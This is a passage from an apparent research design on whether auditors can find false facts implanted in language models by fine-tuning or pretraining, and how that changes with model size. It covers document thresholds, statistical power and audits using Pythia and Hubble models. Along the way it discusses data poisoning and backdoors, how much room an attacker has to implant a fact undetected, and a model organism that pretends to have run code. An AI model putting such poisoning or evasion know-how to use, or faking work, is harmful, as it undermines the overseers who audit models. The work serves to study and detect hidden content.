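*DRIFT* (2026) already provides a partial result for natural content. It trained detectors to predict from activations whether a model's answers were reliable, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. As model size increased, AUROC stayed level on one set of questions and improved on another. A related score, which measures accuracy after discarding the least certain answers, rose by 12.7 points between the smallest and largest models on the harder set. But that score also rises when a model answers more questions correctly. The comparison benefits from using one model family, but its detectors learned from labeled examples and the models had no implanted content, so it is relevant only to the rows about probes.

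Other researchers have noted this gap but have not filled it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) lists its "convenience sample of models and scales" as a limitation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* proposes larger models and larger audits as future work. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the Qwen3.5 family partly because its range of sizes would let others repeat their tests on larger models.

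### Cutting the number of documents

A threshold test measures the smallest number of documents needed for auditors to succeed, rather than how often they succeed after 40,000 documents. This avoids much of the trouble with scores near the top or bottom of a scale.

Researchers could train models of three sizes on 20 of the facts, using 625, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 documents per fact, in addition to the existing runs with 40,000. That requires 360 more adapters. Web pages would replace the missing documents, so that every model trains for the same number of steps. The documents should be spread evenly through training. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed more poisoned documents into each batch, the model had to see more of them before the backdoor worked, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the new content.

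For each model size, researchers can fit a curve to the results to estimate the number of documents at which auditors find half the facts. This number should probably rise with model size under the dilution expectation and fall under the cleaner-representation expectation. But larger models may also need fewer documents to believe a fact, which would lower the number even if their representations were no cleaner. Researchers therefore need a second curve to estimate the number of documents at which the models believe half the facts.

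Suppose a small model reaches the belief threshold at 4,000 documents and the detection threshold at 8,000, while a large model reaches them at 2,000 and 6,000. Detection takes three times as many documents as belief in the large model, but only twice as many in the small one. By that ratio, someone trying to implant a fact undetected would have more room in the large model, as the dilution expectation predicts. The detection threshold alone would seem to support cleaner representations, because auditors can find the facts in the large model after fewer documents.

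The detection threshold could also be lower than the belief threshold, in which case auditors would notice baking words in a model that still recommends 350°F. This may be common when the training data contains no web pages, since a model can learn the topic of its training documents before it adopts their claims.

### How many facts the experiment needs

The number of facts determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. If auditors succeed with probability p₁ at one size and p₂ at another, the number of facts needed at each size is about

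(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if size made no difference, the experiment would still give a positive result 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference.

| Success at one size | Success at the other size | Facts needed at each size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 197 |
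| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 50% | 30% | 91 |

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used five false facts per model. If a study compared two model sizes with five facts at each, Fisher's exact test would give a significant result only for extreme differences, such as five successes against one. If auditors' true success rates were 90% at one size and 70% at the other, the result would be significant about 2% of the time. The chance of a significant result would reach 80% only if auditors always succeeded at one size and succeeded about 17% of the time at the other. Finding no trend in a study this small would therefore be very weak evidence that model size has no effect.

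Auditing each model many times does not solve the problem, because repeated audits of the same fact tend to have the same outcome. If the correlation between them is ρ, then m audits of each of n facts provide as much information as nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent facts. With five facts, 16 audits of each (as in AuditBench) and a correlation of 0.5, the 80 audits would provide as much information as about nine independent facts. Additional random seeds have the same limitation, so most of the compute should go to testing more facts.

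Using the same facts at every model size lets researchers compare each fact with itself. If auditors found every fact in the easier model that they found in the harder one, about 37 facts would be enough to distinguish a 90% discovery rate from a 70% one. Fitting one trend across all six sizes also makes better use of the data than comparing two sizes at a time.

Some facts will not take hold, however. If they failed as often as the behaviors in the thirteen screened AuditBench models, a laboratory would need to start with about 110 facts to end up with 59. It should keep only facts that pass at every size, because otherwise the small models might have an easier set than the large ones.

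Sixty facts are too few to test every prediction about plausibility. Each class would have 15 facts, barely enough to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 50% one. Probe scores and word ranks may reveal smaller differences because they measure how close a method came to succeeding, while an audit records only success or failure.

The number of controls also matters. If an auditor raises no false alarms on 20 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, using a one-sided 95% limit. With only five controls, it could be as high as about 45%.

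With so many measures, some will probably show a trend by chance. The researchers should therefore publish their main test before training begins. It could be how often auditors name the specific false claim in models of different sizes that believe it equally strongly.

### Auditing without the original model

Many real auditors will not have the exact original model, so the audit should be run under three conditions: with the original, with the base model from before chat training, and with no comparison model.

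If dilution makes the shift a smaller share of the activations as models grow, the gap in success between auditors with and without the original model should widen, because the ordinary variation between texts does not shrink along with the shift. A constant gap would count against this version of dilution.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* includes a version of its test that needs no comparison model. This version trains one suspect model on examples of several behaviors and checks which behavior the model learns most easily. The researchers tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, updating 5% of an adapter's weights. An earlier search had shown that this model sometimes pretends to have run code, and on that behavior it reached 64% of the score it got with the full adapter. It reached 0% on angry outbursts and on recommending hard drugs, which the search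 had not found.

To compare model sizes with the same test, researchers could briefly train each cake model on documents about cakes and about four facts it had not learned, then measure how much faster it learned the cake claims than the other facts. Dividing this result by the score after training the whole adapter would partly correct for larger models learning everything faster. But the method has failed on some behaviors. When only 5% of the weights could change, none of five Qwen3 8B organisms readily learned to leave a task unfinished, not even the one that already had this habit. Like the version with a comparison model, this test measures separability more than conspicuousness.

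### Content inserted during pretraining

Fine-tuning adds a fact to a model after pretraining, but hidden content could also come from the pretraining text. Larger models usually train on more text, so the content could become a smaller share of both the model and its training text. An experiment has to vary the two shares separately.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, released open models that allow such experiments. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without inserted text. The insertions include book passages, biographies and test questions, each appearing between 0 and 256 times. They make up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. For the same number of copies, the models memorized a text better when the training set was smaller.

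This seems to conflict with the poisoning experiments. Souly and colleagues also trained their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and whether the backdoor worked still depended on the number of poisoned documents. The kind of content may explain the difference. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so training on ordinary text does little to make the model unlearn it, whereas a book passage competes with many similar passages. A false fact about cakes is probably more like the book passage, because many recipes on the web contradict it.

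Anyone could run a blind audit on the *Hubble* models today. The model without insertions is the control, and if the audit flags a text that the researchers randomly assigned to appear zero times, that is a false alarm. The models also have separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, which Wei and colleagues chose partly to support the logit lens. But there are only two sizes, each altered model contains all the insertions at once, and results for memorized passages may not apply to false claims that a model has learned to treat as true.

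The Pythia models would allow a closer match to the cake experiment. Their developers trained every size on the same text in the same order and published checkpoints from throughout training. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point to add a backdoor. A laboratory could resume training five sizes in the same way, once with the cake documents and once without them as a control. Spread over 1,000 training steps, the 40,000 documents would make up about 1% of the text.

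Each Pythia model should then be trained further on ordinary text. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget inserted text they do not see again, and Souly and colleagues' backdoor weakened with further clean training. Auditing each model at several later checkpoints would show whether the belief and its traces fade at the same rate. If the traces faded first, and sooner in larger models, auditors would have less time to find a fact that a larger model still believed.
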